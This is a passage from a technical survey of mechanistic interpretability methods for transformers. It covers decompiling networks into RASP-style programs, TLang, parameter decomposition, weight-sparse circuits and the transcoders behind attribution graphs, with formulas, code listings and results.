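To find a small part of the program that is enough by itself, Huang and colleagues attach a trainable gate to each connection. A connection normally carries a component's output $A(x)$ to a later component. With the gate in place it carries the mixture $\alpha A(x) + (1-\alpha)\,a^*$, where $a^*$ is a constant that training chooses to do as little damage as possible. This is a form of ablation with a learned constant in place of zero or an average. Training adjusts the constants and the probability $\theta$ that each connection survives, so as to minimise

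$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{original output} \,\|\, \text{pruned output}\big) + \lambda \sum \theta.$$

The first term measures how much the pruned model's output probabilities differ from the original's, and the second is the expected number of remaining connections. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter, less faithful program, so the researchers try many values.

The method works in stages and never writes out the 16 million lines. The first stage prunes connections between whole heads and MLPs, where one cut can remove thousands of variables. The second unfolds the remaining connections into separate paths and tries to split each MLP into functions of one input. The third prunes individual `select` lines.

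The remaining program still contains large matrices of numbers, which the software next replaces, where possible, with named primitives from a library. For matrices, the library includes the identity, written `k==q`, and the identity shifted by one, written `k==q-1`. For MLPs, it includes "leave the input alone" and "turn the largest entry into 1 and the rest into 0". The software tries these in turn and keeps one if the program still agrees well enough with the network. If no primitive fits a matrix, the matrix is trained towards zeros and whole numbers, and a person has to read it as a heat map. Across the published programs, primitives replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP operations.

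Match accuracy determines whether the result counts as a decompilation. It is the share of inputs on which the program and the original model make the same prediction at every position where the model received a training signal, so one differing token in a long answer makes the whole input a mismatch. Huang and colleagues require 90%, which they say they chose by common sense, and take the shortest program that reaches it. They apply this threshold before inserting the primitives, and a few published programs end up below it. One for counting falls from 94% to 86%, and one for an interleaved majority task falls from 92% to 80%.

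Match accuracy is strict about length but lenient in other respects. In tasks with a single right answer, it compares only the top prediction, so a program can pass even if its probabilities are quite different from the network's. It also checks only outputs. The constants, layer-norm factors and split MLPs all come from further training to match the original network's outputs, so the program could reach the right answer by a different computation from the network's.

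### Programs that came out

Two models trained to find the most frequent character in a string show how much pruning can remove. The translation of a one-layer model had 56 lines, and that of a four-layer model had 16,201,616. Both came down to the same three:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Because the list of selectors is empty, every position gets equal attention. Suppose the input is "abb", between a start marker and a separator. At the separator, the program averages five one-hot vectors, so `a1` is 0.2 for "a", 0.4 for "b" and 0.2 for each marker. The identity matrix maps each letter's share to that letter's score and ignores the markers. The library scales its matrices by 10,000, so "a" scores 2,000, "b" scores 4,000, and softmax picks "b".

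A model trained to copy strings without repeated tokens produced the induction circuit. Leaving out the special handling of markers, the program is:

```
s1         = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1         = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2         = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2         = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
logits2    = project(op=(out==EOS))
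prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

After "14 23 6", a separator and a second "14", the model has to produce "23". The first four lines follow the same steps as the RASP version to fetch "23", and the fifth makes it the output. When there is nothing left to copy, the constant in the sixth line makes the end marker the output. The same seven lines apply wherever the match occurs in the string, whereas a circuit diagram tied to particular positions would need a separate connection for each possible position. The C-RASP theorem does not cover this program because it uses `pos`.

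The important part of the sorting program is a matrix whose scores are highest for numbers slightly larger than the current one. No library entry expresses this relation, so the matrix could not be replaced, but its heat map is easy to read. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, the model first outputs 4, because the separator attends to the smallest number, and then 9. At 9, attention favours 10 over 15, and the MLP turns this preference into a definite choice of 10. At 15, no number is larger, so attention spreads out, and the MLP converts the resulting mixture into the end marker.

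Decompiling a model at different points in training can also reveal changes in how it works that can't be seen from its accuracy. Huang and colleagues decompiled two checkpoints of a model that copies strings in which single tokens may repeat but pairs may not. Both checkpoints copy long strings almost perfectly. The earlier one adds two selectors, one matching the current token and one matching the token before it, so the position that matches both has the largest sum. In the later one, an MLP first combines three neighbouring tokens into a single variable.

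### Which models decompile

The main experiments used small transformers with one to four layers, trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. For eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one model generalised to the longer inputs, and decompilation produced programs for all eight. No model generalised on parity, addition or copying strings with many repeats, and decompilation failed on these tasks. It also failed on poorly generalising models for the other tasks.

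The results for formal languages are more mixed. Models for 14 of the 17 languages generalised, and 9 of those could be decompiled. The other five made no mistakes at any tested length, but they could not be decompiled because replacing their layer normalisation with a constant changed their behaviour too much. One of the five was trained on a language that C-RASP cannot express, so there was a theoretical reason to expect difficulty with it. None of the three models that failed to generalise could be decompiled.

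Huang and colleagues then trained ten models from different random seeds for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. For the task of finding the most frequent character, pruning the ten models left seven different computation graphs, but all ten yielded the same program. A program doesn't record which layer or head carries out a step, so two networks can have the same program even when their circuit diagrams differ.

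The link between decompilability and generalisation also had exceptions across seeds. Two of the ten models for the interleaved majority task could be decompiled, although none generalised. For reversing a string, nine could be decompiled but only eight generalised. For copying strings with unique pairs, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled. The overall pattern supports the RASP-Generalization Conjecture, which ties generalisation to short programs, but decompilability is an imperfect sign of both generalisation and short programs.

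### Networks trained to be readable

Another way to obtain a program is to train a network that is constrained to implement one. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023), each attention head reads exactly one named variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. For each query value, the head learns a single key value to match. It attends to the closest matching position, or to the start of the text if there is none, and writes the result to its own part of the residual stream.

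Gradient descent cannot adjust these discrete choices directly, so Friedman and colleagues train a probability for each choice and sample from it using Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces a discrete choice with a smooth approximation. During training, they gradually lower a temperature setting until the samples are effectively discrete. Software then takes the most probable choices and prints a Python program that computes exactly the same function as the network. Programmers can step through this code in an ordinary debugger.

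The model learned an induction circuit on a small in-context learning task and got every test case right. On Weiss and colleagues' suite of RASP tasks, with inputs of 8 or 16 tokens, it scored above 99% on five of seven tasks, but only 76% at listing tokens in order of frequency. Accuracy fell as inputs and vocabularies grew, and in the hardest setting a standard transformer scored more than 50 percentage points higher. Friedman and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy mostly to the training method, because they could write correct programs by hand that it failed to find. The approach did better than a standard transformer at labelling names in news articles, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1 against 70.5.

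An exact program can still be hard to understand. One that sorts strings of up to eight tokens is about 300 lines long, excluding the weights of its final classifier. One of its heads checks for a 1 when producing early positions and for a 4 when producing later ones, and the program combines many such checks to produce its answer. The D-RASP program for sorting has five lines and works on strings more than ten times as long, but it matches its network only 90% of the time.

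Two successors also restrict the architecture. *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) is designed to narrow the performance gap with standard transformers. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents the Discrete Transformer, which replaces the residual stream with a growing list of single numbers. Each attention head ends up copying one number from one earlier position, and each small MLP typically combines two numbers into one.

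Attention heads and MLPs then need different extraction methods. For a head, software tests simple hypotheses, such as "it always attends three positions back" or "it picks the largest value in the last five". For an MLP, symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits its inputs and outputs, such as $2u_1 + u_2$. Working back from the output and substituting these pieces gives a short program. Zhang and colleagues report results comparable to those of an earlier method for recurrent networks, and their method also handles tasks whose intermediate values are not whole numbers. The extracted program approximates the network, whereas Friedman and colleagues' program reproduces it exactly.

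These architectures are useful when someone can choose the network from the start, but they cannot show how an existing model works.

### A decompiler that learns from examples

Tracr can generate unlimited pairs of programs and weights, so decompilation can be treated as a translation problem. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) compiled about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and trained a transformer to translate the weights back into code. They modelled it on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, and used each weight matrix of the compiled model as one input token.

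On 1,000 new programs, the decompiler reproduced just over 30% exactly when it received the correct beginning of the program at each step. It reproduced 26% exactly when it worked from its own previous output, as it would have to in practice. In that mode, 91% of its programs compiled and 73% were functionally equivalent to the original. One equivalent program took the absolute value of a number where the original replaced negative numbers with zero, which made no difference because the number was a count and so never negative.

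The gap between 26% and 73% shows how little one can infer about a program's text from its behaviour. In a sample of 10,000 training programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as another program on a thousand test inputs, but only about 5% were word-for-word duplicates. A decompiler designed only to reproduce a model's behaviour may therefore return a different mechanism from the one in the weights.

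Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that their method is still far from applying to real models. Trained weights are dense, whereas compiled weights are mostly zeros in neat blocks. Their decompiler also has about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it decompiles. Compressed Tracr models, whose weights partly come from gradient descent, might be an intermediate step, but Thurnherr and Riesen have not tried this.

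### Python programs for single attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) study existing language models and seek only a program that predicts where one attention head will attend. They record the head's attention on children's stories from the TinyStories dataset, summarise the strongest weights in a prompt, and ask a language model to write a Python function that maps a sentence to an attention matrix. The function can use standard tools for grammatical analysis. They give the model one round of feedback on the program's best and worst cases, then keep the better version. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the final library of 1,664 programs, one per head across four models, for about $150.

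They score a predicted matrix $B$ against the real matrix $R$ by intersection over union (IoU). For each pair of positions, they take the smaller and the larger of the two attention weights, and then divide the total of the smaller ones by the total of the larger ones:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,s} \min(B_{i,s},\, R_{i,s})}{\sum_{i,s} \max(B_{i,s},\, R_{i,s})}.$$

If a head divides its attention 70 to 30 between two tokens and the program puts all of its attention on the first, the score for that row is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. For each head, Hayes and colleagues report the program written for it and the best program in the library.

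| Model | Best program, mean IoU | Best program was written for another head |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 69% (61% in the appendix) | 95.8% of heads |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 74% (67% in the appendix) | 99.9% of heads |
| Llama-3B | 79% | not measured |

The paper gives two different means for the first two models without explaining the difference. The fourth model, BERT, fits worst, perhaps because its heads can attend in both directions.

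For nearly every head, a program synthesized for a different head fits better than the head's own. Switching to it raises the mean score by 0.15 for GPT-2 and 0.39 for TinyLlama. Hayes and colleagues take this to mean that some functions are general enough to describe many heads. It also means that the synthesis step usually missed the best available program for a head, and that searching a large library made up for this. Many of the best-fitting programs are simple, and programs that attend mostly to the first token fit a large share of GPT-2's heads.

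To test whether the programs could replace the heads, Hayes and colleagues substituted them into the running model, starting with the heads they fit best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Setting the same heads' outputs to zero harmed predictions more than the programs did at every level of replacement in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. In TinyLlama, the two methods had indistinguishable effects until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or zeroed.

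On question-answering tests, the models kept their accuracy with 30% to 40% of heads replaced. Here too deletion often did as well, up to about half the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Surviving the replacement of a head that the model barely needs is weak evidence for a program. The better evidence comes from the heads replaced later, where programs clearly outperform deletion. (Symbolic Circuit Distillation, another way to turn circuits into code, tries to prove the match.)

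These programs also predict only where a head reads, while the original value and output matrices still determine what it copies. Each program works from the raw text, so it can describe a head accurately but omit the rest of the circuit. For example, a program for an induction head can find the earlier copy of a token by searching the sentence, without including the previous-token head that the real induction head depends on.

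### Short programs or bags of heuristics

All these methods work best when there is a compact program to find, and many skills may not have one. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". On their account, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as an operand falling within some range, and raise the scores of the answers that fit. The right answer gets the highest score because enough of these neurons raise it, and no step corresponds to carrying a digit.

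The 300-line sorting program is similar. Friedman and colleagues found a mixture of "brittle heuristics and sensible strategies" in their learned programs, even though the architecture allowed the network to learn a clean algorithm. They suggest reading the more complex programs as collections of separate functions that each contribute to the output.

Huang and colleagues accept that some models work this way. They reply that such models shouldn't generalise to longer inputs and have no short D-RASP program, so they should not decompile. On this view, a failure to decompile is a finding about the model rather than a fault in the method. That argument could excuse any failure, but it can be tested because it predicts that models should decompile if and only if they generalise. The prediction held for the algorithmic tasks in the main experiments but failed for five formal languages and a handful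 of random seeds.

Six models were at least 99.4% accurate on the lengths they had trained on but poor on the longest inputs. They may have run a short program at the training lengths, with decompilation failing only because it also had to match their erratic behaviour on longer inputs. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the first pruning stage on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Three of the six models now passed, but the pruned versions of the other three still almost never matched the originals. A model can thus be nearly perfect on a limited range of inputs whether or not this method can find a short program for it.

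All three failures occurred at the step that made layer normalisation linear, so they do not prove that those models use heuristics. A network might run a simple algorithm that relies on the normalisation. When Huang and colleagues restored the original normalisation and pruned the models that had failed this step, most still needed a large share of their connections. This makes a hidden short program less likely, but the models could still contain one that this pruning cannot isolate.

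The D-RASP experiments show little about arithmetic itself. The addition model solved only half the problems at its training lengths, so there was no competent adder to decompile. Huang and colleagues also think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program. They hope that one might contain short sub-programs, and cite induction heads as a sign that these exist, but have not tried to extract any.

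For language design, whether a model uses one algorithm or many heuristics mostly affects program length. A D-RASP program already ends by adding up scores from separate `project` lines, so it can express a hundred heuristics that each add to an answer's score as easily as one algorithm. But the program would be long, and its reader would need to know which lines matter for a given input.

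## Languages close to the weights and the choice of units

Every name in a formal description has to refer to something in the network. D-RASP takes its variables from paths through the network, but leaves the outputs of MLP layers in unlabelled dimensions until a later step explains them. A language closer to the weights has to describe what those dimensions hold, so its designer must first decide what kind of thing its names refer to.

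### What a name can refer to

There are at least five candidates, and each suits some statements better than others.

| Unit | What it makes easy to state | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | An exact place in the weights, which needs no search | Unrelated jobs that one neuron does |
| Attention head | Movement of information between positions | Jobs that several heads share |
| Sparse feature | The presence of a concept, such as "this token is a name" | Order and distance among related concepts |
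| Curved manifold | Quantities and cycles, such as "40 characters into the line" | The separate directions that individual neurons read |
| Weight component | An operation, such as "read this direction, write that one" | How operations combine at a nonlinearity |

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that attention to the previous token can be spread over several heads. Heads are therefore not always suitable units, even though the architecture defines them and every account of induction so far has relied on a "previous-token head". The researchers trained a four-layer language model in which one head stood out for attending to the previous token. They split that layer's weights into small components and found that one query component and one key component together produced the behaviour. Both had substantial weight in several heads, and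 removing the interaction between them destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had much of it. A description that assigns each step to one head would leave out all but the strongest head.

Sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_c z_c D_c, \qquad z_c \ge 0, \text{ with most } z_c = 0.$$

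Each direction $D_c$ is a candidate feature. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, so the number of named features in the description depends partly on that choice. A larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In the extreme, every training example could get its own feature.

Single directions also represent some concepts poorly. Temperatures and colours vary continuously, and days of the week repeat. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that activations for such concepts in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B lie along smooth curves and surfaces. They call these shapes manifolds, but admit that the word is partly "hope", since nobody has shown that the shapes meet the mathematical definition. The shapes affect the model's behaviour. When the researchers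 gradually moved an activation from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly.

An SAE can represent such a loop cleanly either with a small fixed group of features that spans the plane containing it, or with many narrow features that each respond to one stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues found that trained SAEs mix the two, with redundant features that are only partly selective. In tests on artificial data built from known shapes, the SAE recovered the shapes best when about four features were active at a time. With fewer, it scattered each shape across unrelated groups of features, and with more, redundant features switched on together. A feature labelled "Wednesday" may therefore represent only part of a loop that the description omits. This could also explain why changing one feature often fails to control a model,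 since the change pushes the activation off the curve.

### TLang: features, heads and neurons

TLang, which Rousell developed at Brown University, builds larger structures from features. The paper is undated but cites work from February 2026. A `Feature` is a direction in the residual stream, and its value at a position is the dot product of that direction with the stream. Directions may overlap, so TLang can express superposition, which RASP cannot. An `Expr` is a weighted sum of features and represents what a component reads or writes. TLang has two operations, `Head` and `Neuron`.

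This program, with shortened names, detects two names in a row:

```
prev_head = Head(qk = n_tokens_back(1, 10 * constant),
                 ov_in = [curr_name], ov_out = [prev_name])
both      = Neuron(inp = prev_name + curr_name,
                   threshold = 1, out = predict_name)
```

The embedding sets `curr_name` to 1 on names and 0 elsewhere, and sets `constant` to 1 everywhere. The head looks one position back and copies the value of `curr_name` there into `prev_name`. The neuron adds the two values, subtracts the threshold and applies ReLU. On the text "ask Mary Smith to", the numbers are:

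| Token | `curr_name` | `prev_name` | Sum minus 1 | Neuron writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Mary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smith | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| to | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose the directions for `curr_name` and `prev_name` overlap slightly, with a cosine of 0.1. At "Mary", `prev_name` then has the value 0.1 instead of 0, and the neuron writes 0.1. The program still works, but with a small error like those that superposition probably causes in trained networks.

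The compiler turns each `Expr` into a vector by adding up its features' directions. If the stream has four dimensions, for `constant`, `curr_name`, `prev_name` and `predict_name` in that order, the neuron becomes a row of the MLP's first matrix, a bias and a column of its second:

$$W_{\text{up}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad b = -1, \qquad W_{\text{down}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}^\top.$$

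The head's value matrix gets one row for each thing it reads, and its output matrix one column for each thing it writes:

$$W_V = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}^\top.$$

The query and key matrices also have to deal with position. TLang assumes rotary position embedding (RoPE), a scheme in which the model groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. A `RoPEPair` consists of a query expression $q$, a key expression $k$, an offset angle $\psi$ and the choice of coordinate pair. For pair $i$, the compiler by default writes

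$$W^Q_{2i} = q, \quad W^Q_{2i+1} = 0, \quad W^K_{2i} = \cos(\psi)\, k, \quad W^K_{2i+1} = \sin(\psi)\, k.$$

If the pair turns by $\omega$ per token, its contribution to the attention score, apart from a constant scale, is

$$(q \cdot x_t)(k \cdot x_s)\cos\big(\psi - \omega(t-s)\big),$$

which peaks when the key lies $\psi/\omega$ tokens back. One pair is not enough to pick out the previous token. With $\omega = \psi = 1$ and a strength of 10, the previous token scores 10, but the token seven places back scores 9.6, because the rotation has nearly completed another turn. The helper `n_tokens_back` therefore builds several pairs. When position doesn't matter, the compiler uses the slowest pair, which barely turns over an ordinary text.

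### Induction in TLang

Writing out a feature for every letter would be tedious, so TLang has a second, higher level. A `Categorical` stands for a set of alternatives and lowers to one simple feature per alternative. Rousell then needs only two heads for the induction circuit, which looks like this with the variables renamed:

```
here   = Categorical("here", ALPHABET, embed = same letter)
before = Categorical("before", ALPHABET)
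guess  = Categorical("guess", ALPHABET, unembed = same letter)

step_1 = Head(ov_in = here.all(), ov_out = before.all(),
              qk = n_tokens_back(1, 10 * constant))
step_2 = Head(ov_in = here.all(), ov_out = guess.all(),
              qk = here.match(before, 10, 10))
```

The call to `match` creates one `RoPEPair` per letter, with the current token as the query and the stored previous token as the key. Rousell compiled the circuit and ran it on a text of the form A B … A. At B, `before` read 1.03 for A and −0.04 for M and O, and at the second A the logit for B was 1.04. The readings of −0.04 match the cosine of −1/25 that each pair of 26 directions would have if they were spread as evenly as possible.

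The published listing contains two mistakes that a formal specification should prevent. It omits the `unembed` setting (restored above), without which `guess` would not affect the logits. A comment also assigns the first variable in `match` to the key, but both of Rousell's circuits work only if it is the query.

In the indirect-object circuit, Rousell had to stop the duplicate-token head from counting the current token as its own duplicate. The program makes the head attend equally to the start of the text and to every matching token, including the current one. The head adds 3 to the duplicate signal and subtracts 6 times the share of attention that goes to the start. That share is a half for a new name, giving 3 − 3 = 0, and a third for a name with one earlier copy, giving 3 − 2 = 1. The compiled circuit produced a 1 at the second "John". It also marked the second "to" as a duplicate, which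 did no harm because "to" isn't a name.

For quantities, TLang has a `Range`, which places the numbers 0 to $N$ along a curve:

$$R[c] = \bigoplus_{p=1}^{k} \sqrt{\lambda_p}\,\big(\cos\theta_p c,\; \sin\theta_p c\big), \qquad \theta_p = \frac{2\pi p}{N}.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that each frequency $p$ gets two separate dimensions, and $\lambda_p$ sets the strength of that frequency. The dot product of two points depends only on the difference between their numbers and is largest when the numbers are close. Rousell's example stores a character count of up to 150 with $k = 4$, which takes eight features instead of 150. A head can compare that count with a line's width by rotating one curve against the other. Researchers have reported such curves in a model that places line breaks.

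So far TLang is a language for writing programs, and Rousell has not published a way to extract one from a trained model or to measure how well a program matches a model. The compiled circuits show that the programs work, but they are no evidence that a trained network works the same way. Rousell's indirect-object circuit has three heads, while the one found in GPT-2 small has 26. TLang also does not fit the architecture of GPT-2 small, which uses neither RoPE nor ReLU.

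Scale is another difficulty. An induction head with a separate pair for every token in GPT-2's vocabulary would need about 50,000 pairs, but a head of GPT-2's size has room for only 32. A real head must therefore compress the comparison. According to Rousell, TLang still needs abstractions for compression, noise from training and the sharing of work among many components.

### Splitting trained weights into operations

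Parameter decomposition looks for read and write directions in the weights themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed it because existing factorisations fell short. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to break a matrix into simple parts, cannot find mechanisms in superposition and handles one layer at a time. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives three requirements for the parts: they must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary on any one input, and each should be simple. That version made the method cheaper by using rank-one matrices, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains:

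$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Each weight component reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$, as one channel of a TLang head does. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, so the components can represent operations on overlapping features.

Bushnaq and colleagues added a stricter test during training. A helper network estimates how much each component matters at each token, and training then partly or fully switches off the components estimated not to matter. Some combinations are picked at random and others are searched for because they change the output most, but the output should stay nearly the same in every case. Testing combinations matters because two components may cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing but removing only one changes the output. The method should count both as important. The test also discourages feature splitting,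 because overly narrow components would interfere with one another whenever several were left on.

They applied the method to their model of 67 million parameters, with 38,912 components available for the 24 weight matrices. The decomposition used about 10,000 of them, with an average of 205 active at each token. Further runs with between half and four times as many available components used roughly the same number, whereas transcoder dictionaries grew when given more space. Many components had recognisable functions. For example, one query component responds to verbs such as "is" and works with two key components, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". Others had two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input pointed along the read direction or against it.

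With only the components that the helper network marked as relevant, the model predicted text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training compute. The decomposition also remained vulnerable to the search for damaging combinations. Its outputs differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues think a much better result is possible, though they don't want complete robustness, because a strong enough search can exploit random interference that never matters in practice.

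A circuit can need many more components if it must still work when supposedly irrelevant components are switched back on. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for the fewest components that could produce "her", and found six. These carry femaleness forward from "princess" and identify "lost" as a verb that a pronoun may follow. Alone, they raise the probability of "her" to 0.895, but it falls below 0.0005 when an unfavourable selection of the other components is switched back on. When the circuit also had to withstand such selections, it needed 150 components, and a bad selection still lowered the probability to 0.443. The six-component circuit leaves out whatever stops the model from predicting other words.

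Weight components are also an incomplete language. They are linear, and Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study how they combine at an MLP's nonlinearities, so a list of active components is not enough to compute the output. Their method for grouping components into larger mechanisms considers only those that are important at the same token, so it could miss the link between the query and key sides of an induction head, which act at different tokens.

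Training also took a lot of compute, with 400,000 steps and a helper network whose stream was more than twice as wide as the model's. In a post announcing the work, the researchers nevertheless called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, have since applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, a model more than a hundred times larger. They decompose activations and weights together and link each weight component to the features it reads or writes, which is close to what a TLang program records. They report using the method to recover mechanisms behind the indirect-object circuit.

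### Training networks with mostly zero weights

Another way to get clean units is to train a network with fewer connections to explain, as Gao's team at OpenAI did in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Training starts with a dense network and gradually forces more weights to zero. Barez and colleagues note that fewer than 1% remain active in the sparsest models. Gao's team then pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could still do a given task. Averaged over a set of simple tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

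OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) fully describes a circuit that closes a string in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit uses five channels of the residual stream, two MLP neurons, and one query-key channel and one value channel in a later attention layer. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and the other distinguishes single from double. The attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. These connections can do the task without the rest of the model, and deleting them makes the model fail at it. In TLang, the circuit would take two `Neuron` lines and one `Head` line. Circuits for harder behaviours, such as tracking a variable's type, have only partial explanations so far.

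In a weight-sparse network, even a single weight may be a usable unit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a pipeline that collects contexts for one weight at a time, uses a language model to propose descriptions of them, and keeps the highest-scoring description. The pipeline could explain many of the nonzero weights in sparse models but not those in dense models.

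Small circuits can be misleading here too. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the pruned circuits don't reflect the model's computation. The six-component circuit for "her" had the same problem, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that this problem affects much of the research that finds circuits by pruning.

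In a post about the method, Gao also called these networks extremely expensive to train and run, and thought it unlikely that anyone would pretrain a frontier model this way. Barez and colleagues add that interpretability is hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. OpenAI hopes either to train sparse models more efficiently or to extract sparse circuits from existing dense ones. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) takes the second approach. Gao's team also trained "bridges", linear maps that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. If the bridges are accurate enough, a description of the sparse model could refer to parts of the dense model.

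### Several linked levels

None of these units suits every statement. Compiler engineers faced a similar problem and built MLIR (Multi-Level Intermediate Representation), a framework that can represent one program at several levels of detail. Each level has its own set of operations, called a dialect, and the compiler lowers the program from one dialect to the next.

*An MLIR-Based Compilation Method for Large Language Models* (Hu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that uses two dialects to run language models on specialised chips. The upper dialect, TopOp, has operations such as matrix multiplication and attention, and does not depend on any particular chip. The lower one, TpuOp, adds number formats, memory addresses and the division of work among cores. TopOp keeps attention as a single operation instead of spelling out its multiplications, because the fast ways to perform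 it differ between chips. If the compiler broke attention up too early, it would later have to identify which multiplications belonged together.

Circuit descriptions can lose information in the same way. A `Range` lowers to eight features, and a reader who sees only the features has to work out that they form a curve. If the description keeps both levels and the link between them, a reader can reason about the character count at the upper level and check the weights at the lower one.

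The previous-token step of induction shows what more levels of description would add. The top level could be one line of RASP, "fetch the token one position back". The next level would list the features that the step reads and writes, and the lowest would list the query and key components that implement it across several heads. The top line would stay the same for a network that used a single head, and it would not need rewriting if the lower levels were corrected. TLang has two levels, but it has no weight components and no RASP-like program above those levels.

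Linked levels are useful only if each lower level behaves as the level above it describes. A compiler can mostly guarantee this because it generates the lower level by fixed rules, but interpretability researchers have to compare two descriptions of a network that already exists. They can't expect exact agreement, which even some compilers don't achieve. For example, the compiler of Hu and colleagues rounds numbers when it lowers a model to 8-bit integers, using scales estimated from a small sample of data. A language for circuits could therefore attach a measured error, and the inputs used to measure it, to every link between levels.

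### Writing trained numbers back into source

A compiler translates downwards, but a language for trained networks also has to carry changes back up. Leonhart (2026), in *Sutra*, demonstrates this for networks written in the language from the start. A Sutra program compiles to a graph of tensor operations that gradient descent can train. Its values are vectors from an existing embedding model, which turns words into lists of numbers. Its logic has three truth values: 1 for true, 0 for unknown and −1 for false. Smooth polynomials replace the usual logical operations so that training can pass through them. For example,

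$$\text{AND}(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a + b + ab - a^2 - b^2 + a^2b^2\right)$$

gives 1 when both inputs are 1, and −1 when one is 1 and the other −1.

In the round-trip experiment, a program sorted 24 words into three classes. Its rule for each class requires a word to be similar to that class's prototype vector and dissimilar to the other two. Training adjusted the three prototypes and a single number that multiplies every similarity, and accuracy on those 24 words rose from chance to 100%. Leonhart then wrote the trained number into the source code, in terms such as

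```
1.431431 * similarity(x, own) && !(1.431431 * similarity(x, other))
```

and compiled it again. Given the same prototypes, the new program's logits matched the trained network's to within about $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

The recovered number did not matter much for the task. With the multiplier fixed at 1, training the prototypes alone also reached 100% accuracy, while training the multiplier alone left it at chance. The part that learned to separate the classes, three vectors of 768 numbers each, never became readable source. Leonhart had also written the program's structure beforehand, so training only filled in values and the experiment did not have to discover the structure.

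Sutra computes `&&` ("and") with a polynomial that matches three-valued logic only when the inputs are exactly −1, 0 or 1. That logic normally returns the smaller input, so 0.5 and 0 should give 0, but the polynomial gives 0.125. Similarities usually fall between those three values, so a reader who takes the source for plain logic will sometimes predict the wrong number, even though the source recompiles almost perfectly.

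## Attribution graphs

An attribution graph records how a model arrived at one token on one prompt. Most of its nodes are sparse features, and each edge has a weight that measures how much one node contributed to another. Anthropic's interpretability team published the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a production model.

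### Replacing the MLPs

A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features, but it doesn't explain how an MLP layer turned earlier features into later ones. A transcoder does, because it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input:

$$a = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a.$$

JumpReLU keeps a value if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. Each feature reads one direction, applies a threshold and writes another direction, much like a `Neuron` in TLang. Training penalises prediction error and feature activity, so few features are active at once.

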